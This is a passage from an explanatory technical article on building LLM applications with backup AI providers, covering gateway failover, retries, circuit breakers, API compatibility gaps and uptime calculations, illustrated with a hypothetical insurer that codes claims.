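# Using several AI providers: protection against outages and protection against wrong answers

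## Two things a backup AI provider might protect against

Many organizations build software that sends requests to another company's large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. When that company's service goes down, the software stops working too. A common precaution is to hold accounts with two or more AI companies, so that the software can send a request to another company if the first does not answer.

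An AI service can fail by not answering or by answering wrongly. A backup provider is an obvious remedy for a missing answer, since it can supply one. It is a much less obvious remedy for a wrong answer, because its model may make the same mistake and, in the usual setup, receives no requests while the first provider's service is up.

### Developers, hosts and providers

Several companies can be involved in supplying a model to the software that uses it. The developer trains the model, as OpenAI does with GPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. A host runs the model on its computers and answers requests. A provider sells access to the model. Often one company does all three, as when an insurer buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

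A model can be available from several hosts, including hosts that also run competing developers' models. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), OpenAI's models arrived there in April 2026, a day after OpenAI and Microsoft revised an agreement that had tied most of OpenAI's services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that AWS now runs both Claude and the GPT models on the same infrastructure.

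The company that sells access to a model also doesn't always host it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a product that customers reach and pay for through an AWS account, but Anthropic runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS runs it. According to the same Anthropic documentation, requests to the Claude Platform on AWS may go to Anthropic's primary cloud. A company that signs one contract with Anthropic and another for this product could therefore end up using the same host under both contracts.

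Software communicates with a provider through an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed format for requests and replies. A request specifies a model and the messages it should respond to. The reply contains the model's text and a numeric status code. A code of 200 means success, 429 means the customer has sent too many requests, and 500 or above means a problem at the server. Many providers offer an OpenAI-compatible API, which uses the message format OpenAI introduced, so a customer can switch between them with little new code.

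A gateway is software that sits between an application and several providers and chooses where to send each request. According to *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), gateways such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter appeared in 2023 and 2024. When the first-choice provider fails to answer, a gateway can send the request to a backup, which is called failover. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) judge that gateways have largely solved the problem of availability, meaning that a well-formed response comes back even when one provider fails. They work at Metriqual, which has its own gateway, so they have both experience of the matter and an interest in it. But their claim is modest, since a well-formed response can still be wrong.

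### Missing answers and wrong answers

Engineers distinguished between outages and wrong answers long before language models existed. Kuz and Heiser (2020) give the usual terms in *Fault Tolerance*, a set of university lecture notes. A server has an omission failure when it does not respond to a request, a timing failure when it responds outside the allowed time, and a response failure when its response is incorrect.

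*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a widely used classification, defines the delivery of incorrect information as a content failure. It also distinguishes failures by whether the user is warned. A failure is signaled if a mechanism checks the service, detects the failure and raises an alarm, and unsignaled otherwise.

When a language model gives no answer, the software nearly always gets a signal, because it receives an error code or its time limit runs out. A wrong answer usually comes with no signal. The HTTP status code shows only whether the exchange of messages worked, so a successful request returns 200 whether the model's text is right or wrong.

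A wrong or harmful answer that arrives as a normal, successful response is a silent failure. Pandey and Singh use "silent" for any failure that returns code 200 and passes the standard health checks. In one of their cases, two processes handling the same conversation overwrote each other's records. Earlier turns disappeared and the answers got worse, but every request counted as a success. This fault was in the software around the model. Their classification also covers the model's own mistakes, but they found no such case documented well enough to include in their catalog.

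Some terms have different meanings in the older literature. Avižienis and colleagues use "outage" for any period of incorrect service, including wrong answers, but AI companies and their customers use it for a period when requests go unanswered or return errors. Avižienis and colleagues also use "silent failure" for a service that delivers nothing at all.

Protecting against outages and protecting against wrong answers require different kinds of diversity. Providers have availability diversity if they are unlikely to be down at the same time. Models have behavioral diversity if they are unlikely to give the same wrong or harmful output to the same input. A customer can have one without the other. Either can be smaller than it looks because of a common cause, which is a single fault or event that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. For example, two providers might go down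 together because a data center they share fails, or two models might give the same wrong answer because they learned from texts containing the same error.

### What changes when the backup takes over

The smallest change is to run the same model on another host. OpenRouter sells a gateway that does this by default when a host returns an error or rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. This can protect well against missing answers, provided the hosts do not share the equipment that failed.

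A backup provider that runs the same model can do little against wrong answers. Avižienis and colleagues explain that, in backup systems generally, identical copies are enough to survive hardware faults, assuming that pieces of hardware fail independently. A reproducible design flaw is present in every copy, so surviving it takes versions that people have designed and built separately, an approach the paper calls design diversity. A model's tendency to misread a certain sort of insurance claim is a flaw of this kind, and it remains when the model runs on another host. Switching hosts helps only if the old host caused the wrong answer. A host can do this by serving an "over-quantized" copy of a model, one whose internal numbers the host has rounded too coarsely in order to save computing resources. OpenRouter's guide mentions blocking such a host.

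A customer can instead switch to another model from the same developer. This avoids some errors that would recur on a new host, such as those caused by a request that is too long for the original model or blocked by its content filter. It can also help when an outage affects only one model. On 8 November 2026, according to Anthropic's status log (2026), a problem with Claude Fable 5.1 lasted 14 minutes, and a customer could in principle have moved to a different Claude model. Eight days later, a 73-minute problem affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other Claude models, so the same move might not have helped. A different model may well answer correctly where the first was wrong, but a developer is likely to reuse data and training methods from one model to the next, so their mistakes probably have a common cause.

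Switching to a model from another developer changes the most, and in principle it can protect against both outages and wrong answers, but neither protection is automatic. If a customer uses Claude on Bedrock with a GPT model on Bedrock as the backup, one fault at AWS could make both unavailable. The backup may also repeat the first model's wrong answers, because models from different developers share many mistakes.

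OpenRouter switches to a different model only if the customer has asked for it because, in its view, only the customer can decide which model should answer. That seems right, since a different model may answer any request differently. Running the same model on a different host should change the answers little, beyond the random variation that models show anyway.

### An insurer with two providers

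A hypothetical insurer uses software that reads each claim and codes it A (pay at once), B (ask for more documents), C (send an adjuster) or D (refer to fraud investigators). Its primary AI provider is up 99.5% of the time and its backup 99.94%. The providers' models come from different developers, and each miscodes 10% of claims.

The example is invented, but its uptimes are realistic. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for the Claude API over the 90 days to 26 August 2026, or just under 12 hours of downtime. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites a lower figure for the 90 days to late April, about 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of downtime. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, but cautioned that this figure combines all models, subscription tiers and error types, and that a given customer may see something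 different. The 10% error rate is a round number chosen for the example. A real rate would depend on the model, the claims and how clearly the insurer had defined its codes.

Suppose first that the insurer has only the primary provider, and that claims arrive evenly over time. Of every 10,000 claims, 50 arrive during an outage and get no code. The other 9,950 get a code, and 995 of those codes are wrong. The chance that a claim is coded correctly is 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.6%.

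Miscoding therefore spoils about twenty times as many claims as outages do, but the provider's uptime figure doesn't include it. Avižienis and colleagues define availability more strictly, as readiness for *correct* service, so a figure based on their definition would include miscoding.

The insurer now adds a backup provider and receives two claims. The first is for a burst pipe and arrives while the primary provider is down. The insurer's software sends the claim and either gets an error or reaches its time limit. Both clearly signal a failure, so a gateway can send the claim to the backup provider. The backup's model returns C, and an adjuster visits the house. The outage delays the answer by a few seconds instead of preventing it. The answer has the same 10% chance of being wrong as any other.

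Another customer reports storm damage to a roof on a day when both providers are working normally. The right code is again C. The primary provider's model returns D in the correct format with status code 200, so the software passes the honest customer's claim to the fraud investigators and never sends it to the backup provider. OpenRouter acknowledges this limit in its guide and advises customers to validate responses themselves when correctness matters.

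### Two conditions for catching a wrong answer

The backup could prevent the error on the roof claim only under two conditions. First, the models must err differently, so that the backup's model returns something other than D for this claim. Second, the system must send the claim to both models even when nothing appears to be wrong, and then use both answers.

Error agreement, the measure for the first condition, is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the backup's model repeats the first model's wrong answer, the second answer only makes the mistake look more credible. A cross-check meets the second condition because the system asks two or more models the same question and acts on whether their answers agree.

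Protecting against wrong answers also takes more copies than protecting against missing ones. Under the standard rule, as given by Kuz and Heiser, *k* + 1 copies are enough to survive *k* failures if failed components simply stop in a way that others can detect. If failed components can return wrong results, the system needs 2*k* + 1 copies, so that the correct ones still form a majority when all *k* faulty ones give the same wrong result. Surviving a single failure therefore takes two copies in the first case and three in the second. An insurer with two models can see that one returned C and the other D, but it needs a third opinion, from a person or another model, to decide between them. The rule also assumes that no more than *k* copies fail at once, so the majority of three models will be wrong if the roof claim misleads two of them in the same way.

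Both conditions are older than electronic computers. In 1834, when a computer was a person who did calculations, Dionysius Lardner wrote in an *Edinburgh Review* article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine that the surest check on errors was to give the same computation to "separate and independent computers", and that the check was even more decisive if they worked "by different methods". *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, quotes the passage.

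## How a gateway sends a request to another provider

When the burst-pipe claim arrives during an outage, the insurer's software sends the gateway the same request as on any other day, and the gateway sends it to another provider.

Each message in the request has a role. A system message holds the insurer's standing instructions, including the meaning of codes A to D. A user message holds the claim, and assistant messages hold any earlier replies from the model. In the OpenAI format, the software normally sends all the messages with every request, because the model retains no information between requests.

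The gateway then adapts the request to the first provider. Sometimes only the model name and the API key, the secret code that identifies the customer, need replacing, as when switching from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral in Traefik's *AI Gateway Failover*, a guide to one commercial gateway. Anthropic's own format keeps the system message separate from the conversation, so the adapter that Pandey and Singh wrote for their experiments moves that message and relabels the roles. Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source product, translates OpenAI-style requests for several providers and lets the customer add fields that only one provider accepts.

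In outline, a gateway with one backup runs a loop like this:

```
for provider in [primary, backup]:
    if circuit_breaker(provider) is open:
        continue                      # skip this provider for now
    for attempt in [0, 1, 2]:
        reply = send(translate(request, provider), time_limit)
        if reply.status is 200:
            return reply              # the text is not examined
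        if reply is not (a timeout, 429 or 500-504):
            return reply              # for example, a malformed request
        before the next attempt, wait
            min(30, 2^attempt + random(0, 1)) seconds
return the last error
```

The loop returns the first reply with code 200, whatever its text, so a wrong answer passes straight through.

### Errors that trigger a switch

A provider that is down may not send any response code, so the gateway has to wait for a time limit to expire. Switching to a backup then takes longer than when requests fail immediately, and each retry adds another wait. An example configuration in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* allows 10 seconds per call and three retries, so 40 seconds could pass before the backup receives the request. LiteLLM warns that the application's own time limit may run out first, in which case the backup can't help.

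According to *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up*, by Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, the company's gateway shortens the wait by starting a second call if the first has not returned an answer within a certain time. It uses whichever answer arrives first. This duplicates some work. UC San Diego, which runs an AI service for its staff and students, warns users that even an ordinary retry can produce a second answer and a second charge.

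Waiting usually resolves a 429, the code for too many requests. But Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists another cause, reaching the account's monthly spending cap. Retries then fail until access resumes, so only another provider can help.

The server errors include an internal error (500), an unavailable service (503) and a timeout (504). Traefik's example switches to another provider when it receives a 429 or any code from 500 to 504. That suits the example, which tries OpenAI first, but a customer who copied it with Claude first would not switch on a 529, the code Anthropic's API returns when it is overloaded. The circuit breaker in the same guide counts every code from 500 to 599, so it would divert the traffic after enough 529s, but the application would receive the errors until then.

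Most other codes in the 400s indicate a fault in the request or the account. UC San Diego advises against retrying requests that fail with 400 (malformed request), 401 or 403 (no permission), or 404 (not found) unless something has changed, but Salesforce sends requests that fail with 401, 403 or 404 to its backup. Both policies make sense, because an invalid key will fail again at the same provider, but the backup uses a different key.

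Refusals are harder to classify. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that when the safety filters on Claude 5 models decline a request, the API may return a normal response marked as a refusal. A gateway that checks only status codes would pass this response on as an answer. OpenRouter's fallback triggers include moderation refusals, but only those that arrive as errors. For some models, Anthropic can itself retry a declined request on another Claude model.

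### Retries and circuit breakers

The waiting rule in the loop makes each pause roughly twice as long as the last, and its random part keeps requests that failed together from being retried together. Pandey and Singh adopted it after a simpler rule failed in a test. They had moved 100 simultaneous conversations to a free Gemini account that allowed 15 requests a minute. Gemini rejected most of the requests, and the software making them retried them all at once exactly two seconds later. This repeated until the software crashed.

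Pandey and Singh conclude that growing, randomized waits between retries are enough to prevent such a "retry storm". Their evidence is thin, because their final tests dropped Gemini and used only Anthropic as the backup. Better timing also doesn't raise an account's rate limit. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes however the software spaces them. A working backup needs a rate limit high enough to handle the primary provider's traffic, and the customer may have to pay for capacity that sits idle most of the year.

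A circuit breaker temporarily stops traffic to a provider that keeps failing. It counts recent failures and "opens" once they pass a threshold, after which the gateway sends that provider no requests for a set time. New requests go directly to the backup without waiting for the primary to fail, and the primary has time to recover. Traefik's breaker then restores traffic gradually. OpenRouter uses a milder version, which moves a failing host to the back of the queue without blocking it.

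| Gateway | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Traefik, example settings | Over 30% of responses are server errors, or over 10% of calls hit network errors | No traffic for 30 seconds, then a gradual return over 20 seconds |
| LiteLLM, example settings | More than 3 failed calls within 30 seconds | No traffic for 30 seconds |
| Salesforce | At least 40% of traffic to OpenAI fails within 60 seconds | All traffic goes to the backup for 20 minutes |
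| OpenRouter | A significant outage within the last 30 seconds | The gateway tries other hosts first |

A 30-second pause returns customers to their preferred provider sooner than a 20-minute one, but traffic may bounce back and forth if that provider has only partly recovered. Salesforce cites this bouncing as a reason for its breaker. Its 20-minute pause does little harm because the backup runs the same model as the primary. If the backup ran a different model, users would get that model's answers for 20 minutes, possibly well after the outage had ended.

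### Another host or another model

When OpenRouter chooses a host for the requested model, it first sets aside any that have had recent outages. Among the rest, it favors cheaper hosts, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. If host A charges $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and host C charges $3, A is nine times as likely to be tried first. Host B, which charges $2 but has just had an outage, is tried last. OpenRouter moves to the next model on the customer's list only after all the hosts have failed. It goes through the list once, and if the last model also fails, it returns that model's error to the customer.

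LiteLLM uses group names to distinguish the two kinds of switch. The customer gives one name to a group of deployments, each a model at a particular host. A retry can use another deployment in the group, and a fallback moves to a different group. Customers can set separate fallbacks for requests that are too long, requests that a content filter blocks, and all other errors. However, a group's name doesn't have to match the models in it. An example in LiteLLM's *Router* puts GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model under the name "gpt-3.5-turbo". With a configuration like that, a retry could change the model.

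Traefik's example changes the model at every step, from GPT-4o to Mistral Large to Mistral Small. Both Mistral models are at the same web address, so an outage of Mistral's whole service would probably make the last step fail too.

In Cloudflare's *Fallbacks*, the customer writes out a full request for each provider, so the providers can end up with different instructions. In its example, the first request, to a Llama model, includes a system message asking for a friendly assistant, and the backup request, to GPT-4o mini, leaves it out. The omission is harmless there, but if the insurer made the same mistake, its backup would receive claims without the definitions of the four codes. Cloudflare returns a number showing which request in the sequence succeeded, so the insurer could trace the bad codes to the backup.

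Some operators switch providers by hand. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, describes how its staff do this in *AI Gateway*, a runbook (a written procedure for handling incidents). GitLab builds the choice of model for each feature into its deployed software, and changing it normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. With the runbook's procedure, it takes two to five minutes. An engineer edits a setting that overrides the default models, records the change, and reruns the latest deployment, because an older one could undo recent security fixes. After the incident, the engineer removes the override.

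GitLab's worked example moves two features from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Google's cloud to the same model on Bedrock, so only the host changes. The two to five minutes don't include the time staff need to notice the problem and decide to act. In an outage as short as the 14-minute one at Anthropic on 8 November 2026, a manual switch might save a few minutes, while an automatic one could save nearly all 14. But a person can also react to problems that don't show up in status codes, and GitLab's runbook covers "severe degradation" as well as outages.

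### What an OpenAI-compatible API fixes and leaves open

An OpenAI-compatible API specifies how software writes a message, which roles a message can have, and the general form of errors. It also specifies the syntax of tool calls, which are the model's structured requests for the application to run a function, such as looking up a policy number. But compatibility can be partial. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the format's fields for customers who want to use Claude through OpenAI's code library, and many of those fields have no effect.

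Anthropic's endpoint silently ignores `seed`, which customers use to make answers more repeatable, and `reasoning_effort`, which sets how much a model reasons before answering. It also ignores `strict`, which is supposed to guarantee that a tool call has the structure the customer specified. If the insurer relies on `strict` to get valid policy numbers from a GPT model, it loses that guarantee without receiving an error when Claude takes over through this endpoint.

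The endpoint rejects some other settings, including `temperature`, which controls how random the output is. An insurer that wants consistent codes might set it to 0, but Claude 4.7 and later models return a 400 error for any value below 1. Requests that had worked for months at OpenAI would then fail at the backup during the first real outage, with an error that many gateways don't retry. A rejected field is easier to discover in a test than an ignored one, which can go unnoticed for much longer.

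Even the order of the messages can change. OpenAI's format allows system messages anywhere in a conversation, but Anthropic's endpoint moves them all to the beginning. If the insurer's software adds an instruction halfway through a conversation to apply the storm rules from then on, Claude will receive it as an instruction for the whole conversation. Anthropic presents the endpoint as a way to test Claude and recommends its native API for several of the missing features. A gateway that translates into the native format can avoid some of these problems, but it can't fix a prompt tuned for a GPT model. Anthropic suggests reworking such prompts.

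Gateways also depart from the format by design. OpenAI's *Streaming events* allows the last piece of a streamed answer to contain an empty list where the text would normally be. OpenRouter says many programs crash on the empty list, so its gateway puts a blank entry there instead.

None of this defines a good answer. According to OpenRouter, developers call a routing layer "the DNS of AI", after the system that translates internet names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The two are alike in rerouting, since software can also ask a second DNS server when the first is down, but DNS has a record of the correct answer. The owner of an internet name publishes its address, and the DNS standards require the name's official servers to hold copies of that record. Anyone can check a server's reply against it, and the backup gives the same answer as the primary, apart from an occasional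 out-of-date copy. The insurer has no such record for the damaged roof, and replies of C and D both fit the OpenAI format.

### Answers that break off halfway

Many applications stream answers, showing the words as the model produces them. This makes failover harder, because the provider sends code 200, which signals success, before the answer begins. Any later error arrives inside the stream. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* gives the example of an overload, which would normally produce code 529 but here appears partway through the response. The error can also be the only thing in the stream, so OpenRouter advises customers to treat a 200 with an error and no text as a failure.

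If the user has seen nothing yet, the gateway can start again with another provider. Once part of the answer is on the screen, every option has a drawback. API7's *Mid-Stream Fallback* describes two options for the company's AISIX gateway. By default, AISIX ends the stream with an error and omits the usual end marker, so the application can tell the answer is incomplete. Customers can instead have a second model continue the answer. AISIX sends that model the original messages, the partial answer and an instruction to continue without repeating anything, and the user sees what looks like one answer.

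API7 warns that the joined answer may repeat itself, change style or drift in meaning. AISIX does not try to continue an answer once the first model has begun a tool call or sent some of its reasoning, or when the answer has to be valid structured data. As API7 describes the method, AISIX puts the partial answer in a final assistant message. Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that end with an assistant message, so a continuation sent to them this way would fail. Anthropic now recommends quoting the partial answer in a user message instead.

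Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith groups, advises developers not to continue answers automatically when the content is factual or high-stakes, because an error could slip in where one model took over from the other. It suggests starting the answer over or having the user review it. The insurer's answers are one letter long, so it has no reason to stream them and can just ask again.

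### Conversation history

A backup can answer a question about something the user mentioned earlier only if it receives the earlier messages. To test how much this matters, Pandey and Singh wrote 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message stated a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, the middle ones were about unrelated subjects, and the last asked for the fact. The test software then simulated a failure of the primary model, GPT-4o mini, and sent the question to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

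They ran the whole set five times, which gave 750 switches for each of two methods. When Claude received the full conversation, it recalled the fact in 744 cases, or 99.2%. In the other six, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date. It never recalled the fact when it received only the last message. GPT-4o graded the answers that did not repeat the fact word for word, and its grades had matched human labels on 19 of 20 trial examples.

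The experiment's zero result follows from its design, since a model can't recall a made-up name it has never received. Pandey and Singh describe sending only the last message as standard practice among gateways. Yet in their own survey of existing products, they report that LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the backup and that Portkey resends the same content. Traefik also stores the whole request and replays it. In the OpenAI format, that request normally includes the full conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that these gateways lose history.

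The 99.2% is more informative because it shows that one developer's model can continue a conversation that began with another's, at least when the task is to repeat a plainly stated fact. The paper's margin of error, 98.3% to 99.6%, is probably too narrow, because it treats five runs of the same 150 conversations as 750 separate conversations. For a single run with 149 successes, Pandey and Singh give 96.3% to 99.9%. Sending the full history added 59 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with a typical response time of more than four seconds.

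Switching providers can lose part of the conversation history. An application that leaves the conversation in the provider's storage can't retrieve it during an outage. Salesforce decides how many turns to pass to the new model, so the model may not receive the beginning of a long conversation. Some models also return their reasoning in encrypted form for the application to send back with the next message, but another provider can't decrypt it. LiteLLM removes the encrypted reasoning during a switch and keeps a readable summary where one exists, so the backup model has to redo the reasoning from the visible messages.

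A gateway that stores conversations itself can also mix them up. Pandey and Singh's first version kept all histories in one shared store. It worked with 5 simultaneous conversations, but with 100 the success rate fell to about 28% because Claude received fragments of other people's conversations. They fixed this by giving each conversation its own copy. At the insurer, the same fault could show one customer's claim to another.

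## How much uptime a second provider adds

When the primary provider is down, a gateway can complete a request only if the backup is working. The value of a second provider therefore depends on how often both are down at once. They should rarely fail together if most outages are confined to one company, and OpenAI has published accounts of two that were.

### Two outages inside OpenAI

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services slowed down or stopped, and the last took more than four hours to recover. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the incident began with a monitoring tool that engineers had added to make the services more reliable.

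OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers managed by software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which answers customers' requests, and a control plane, which manages the cluster. The new tool's settings made every computer in a cluster send the control plane requests that took a lot of work to process, and more work in larger clusters. In the largest clusters, thousands of computers sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control planes.

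The data plane could have kept running for a while without the control plane, but its services used DNS to find one another, and DNS depended on the control plane. Each computer cached recent DNS records, so the damage stayed hidden until those records expired over the next 20 minutes. This delay gave the rollout time to reach every cluster. Engineers had tested the tool the day before and seen no problem, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

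The engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, just as customers began to notice. But they couldn't remove the tool without the control planes, which were too overloaded to access. They first had to shrink clusters, block some requests and add control-plane servers. The API had largely recovered by 5:36 p.m. and fully by 7:38.

The second outage lasted longer but was only partial. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update restarted the network software on many of OpenAI's GPU servers, the machines that run its models. The restart conflicted with another networking program that OpenAI had installed, and the servers lost their connections. OpenAI reports that errors peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API, and were worst between 2 and 8 a.m. on 10 June. The company had no tool for restoring the connections quickly, so engineers reinstalled the servers'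 software. The API took almost 13 hours to recover fully.

Both faults came from the way OpenAI had set up its machines. Anthropic and Google did not run OpenAI's monitoring tool or its combination of network programs, so neither fault could spread to them. A backup at either company would have helped if it was up and had room for the extra traffic. Another OpenAI model would have been little use in December, when everything at OpenAI was failing.

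Some circuit breakers might not have tripped during the June outage. A customer who saw the API's peak error rate of 25%, all as server errors, would have stayed below the thresholds of Salesforce's breaker (40%) and Traefik's example (30%). The gateway would have kept trying OpenAI first and used the backup only for requests that failed. These customers would still have received answers, but some would have waited longer for them.

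### Combined availability

Suppose that one provider is up for a fraction *a*₁ of the time and another for a fraction *a*₂. They are down for 1 − *a*₁ and 1 − *a*₂. If their outages are independent, meaning that an outage at one makes an outage at the other neither more nor less likely, the chance that both are down is the product of those two fractions. At least one of them is then up for this fraction of the time:

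1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, an article from early September 2026, gives the uptimes that the companies had published for the previous 90 days. OpenAI's APIs were up 99.94% of the time and the Claude API 99.5%. These are also the uptimes of the hypothetical insurer's backup and primary. Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, which gives the following:

| Arrangement | Share of time down | Minutes down in 90 days |
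|---|---|---|
| Claude API alone | 0.5% | 648 |
| OpenAI's APIs alone | 0.06% | 78 |
| Both, with independent outages | 0.0003% | 0.4 |

If the two providers' outages were independent, the backup would reduce the insurer's downtime from almost 11 hours a quarter to about 23 seconds. Out of a million claims, 5,000 would arrive while the primary was down, but only three would arrive while both were down. The share of claims that get the right code would rise only from 89.55% to just under 90%, because each model miscodes one claim in ten.

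The 23 seconds is a best case, in which the gateway switches instantly and never fails. A gateway with 99.99% uptime would be down for 13 minutes a quarter, more than 30 times as long as both providers are expected to be down at once. The insurer would then gain more from a better gateway than from a third provider.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the two providers' outages are independent. Joint downtime is OpenAI's 78 minutes multiplied by the share of those minutes in which Claude is also down. Under independence, that share is 0.5%. If it were 10%, joint downtime would be 7.8 minutes, 20 times as long as under independence. In the worst case, Claude would be down for all 78 minutes.

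But even in the worst case, the backup would cut the insurer's downtime by 88%, from 648 minutes to 78, so the insurer can be confident that the backup is useful without knowing much about how the outages are related. It would need to know far more before promising its own customers 99.999% uptime, which allows only 1.3 minutes of downtime a quarter. A company with OpenAI as its primary and Claude as its backup would be less certain of a benefit, since in the worst case Claude would be down whenever OpenAI was.

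### What uptime figures and user reports measure

The calculation is only as accurate as the uptimes used in it, and these change quickly. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic reported 99.17% uptime for the Claude API over the previous 90 days. That is nearly 18 hours of downtime, up from under 11 hours in the September figure. OpenAI's reported API uptime rose to 99.99% for the winter, which amounts to about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days, a sixth of the September figure.

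Chat products also tend to have lower uptime than APIs. Notebookcheck reported September uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai. A company whose staff use these products directly should use those figures in the formula. It would still gain less uptime than the formula gives, because staff would have to notice an outage and switch by hand.

A minute of downtime in these figures may represent a longer partial outage, in which the service still worked for some customers. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri et al., 2025) describes a convention, used by OpenAI among others, that counts a minute of partial outage as 30% of a minute of major outage. All 25 outages in its data for Anthropic's API were partial, so their 1,675 minutes counted as 502 minutes of downtime. If Anthropic's September figure followed the same convention and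 again included only partial outages, its 648 minutes would represent 36 hours of partial outage.

Company-wide averages can also hide a long outage of one model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's systems for running AI models between April and June 2025. About 96% affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses where the systems receive requests. Such an incident barely changes the company's average, but a customer who depends on that endpoint may get no answers. That customer doesn't necessarily need another company, since a different endpoint at the same one may still be working.

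About 74% of these incidents produced error code 500, which normally makes a gateway switch to the backup provider. Another 10% produced 408, a timeout code. The list in Traefik's example doesn't include 408, so a customer who copied it might have received the error instead of an answer from the backup.

The monitoring behind uptime figures misses some incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Of the serious incidents the researchers studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid model output.

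User reports don't depend on the companies' own definitions, but they measure complaints rather than downtime. Downdetector, a website owned by the network-testing company Ookla, collects these reports from people having trouble with a service. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary on an engineering society's blog, covers US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four AI products had a combined 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

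Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2. Taken literally, Claude had a disruption on 43% of the days in that quarter. Claude's growth probably explains part of this. Ookla took each median over the full period, according to NoCode.tech, a site for people who build software without programming. If a service gains users quickly, its quieter early months lower its median, so it passes the threshold more easily later. Claude's average daily reports tripled between February and March 2026. Growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's own uptime figure was also poor that spring, at about 99.05%.

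The number of reports also depends on how many people use a product and what they are trying to do. On 3 September 2026, when several services had trouble, reports peaked at over 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, although Claude's main incident lasted almost an hour longer. Gemini drew around 500 reports with no official outage. Many complaints concern logins or missing chat histories, which would not affect the insurer's software. Ookla's counts are therefore better evidence that disruptions have become a common nuisance than of how long an API was down.

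### Whether companies fail together

Chu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether outages are independent. They collected the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI reported for eight services through August 2024. For each pair of services, they counted the days on which both had an outage.

Services from the same company often failed together. On days when ChatGPT had an outage, OpenAI's API had one 49% of the time. The link was much stronger at Anthropic, where the Claude chatbot had an outage on 24 of the 25 days when the API had one. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study, while 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. An Anthropic customer who switched to the chatbot when the API failed would usually have found that it was having problems too.

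Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and suggest that customers can use one company as a backup for another. The advice is sound, but their counts don't fully support the finding of no correlation. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of days over its whole record. If their outages were unrelated, we would expect about three shared days, and seven or more would occur about 4% of the time.

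Some of this excess has ordinary explanations. ChatGPT's record starts in February 2023 and Claude's in July, so the 11% includes months in which no overlap was possible. Both companies also have more incidents on weekdays. If every outage at both had fallen on a weekday, which is the extreme case, the expected number of shared days would rise to about 4.5, and seven or more would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

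The two APIs matter more to a customer who is building software, and their outages show the opposite pattern. OpenAI's API had an outage on only 1 of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, or 4%, compared with about 7% of all days in its own record. Both pairs have too few shared days to show whether the two providers' outages are related, but the counts make it unlikely that the two APIs usually failed on the same days.

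Two services can also have outages on the same day without being down at the same time. On days when they had outages, ChatGPT's lasted 82 minutes on average and Claude's 104. If each began at a random time of day, they would overlap about one time in eight. If both began between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time, when incidents were most frequent, they would overlap about one time in three. At those rates, the seven days when both had outages would include one or two overlaps. On the other days, one service would have been working whenever the other was down.

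Shared working hours can make joint downtime more likely even when the companies have no equipment in common, because engineers at both tend to change their systems, and customers tend to use them most heavily, at similar times. But even if all the outages at both companies fell at random within the same 40 hours of the week, joint downtime would be only 4.2 times what the formula gives, because a week has 168 hours. For the September figures, that means 1.6 minutes a quarter instead of 0.4. Joint downtime much longer than that would need another explanation, such as a shared cloud provider.

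The study's data are also old. Chu and colleagues noted that in 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's. OpenAI's models joined Claude on Amazon's cloud in April 2026, so a customer can now more easily choose two developers whose models run on the same cloud.

A newer record covers January 2025 to October 2026. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, combined official status pages with other reports to build a registry of outages at 30 providers. It includes the following disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and 24 hours:

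| Company | Disruptions | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 |
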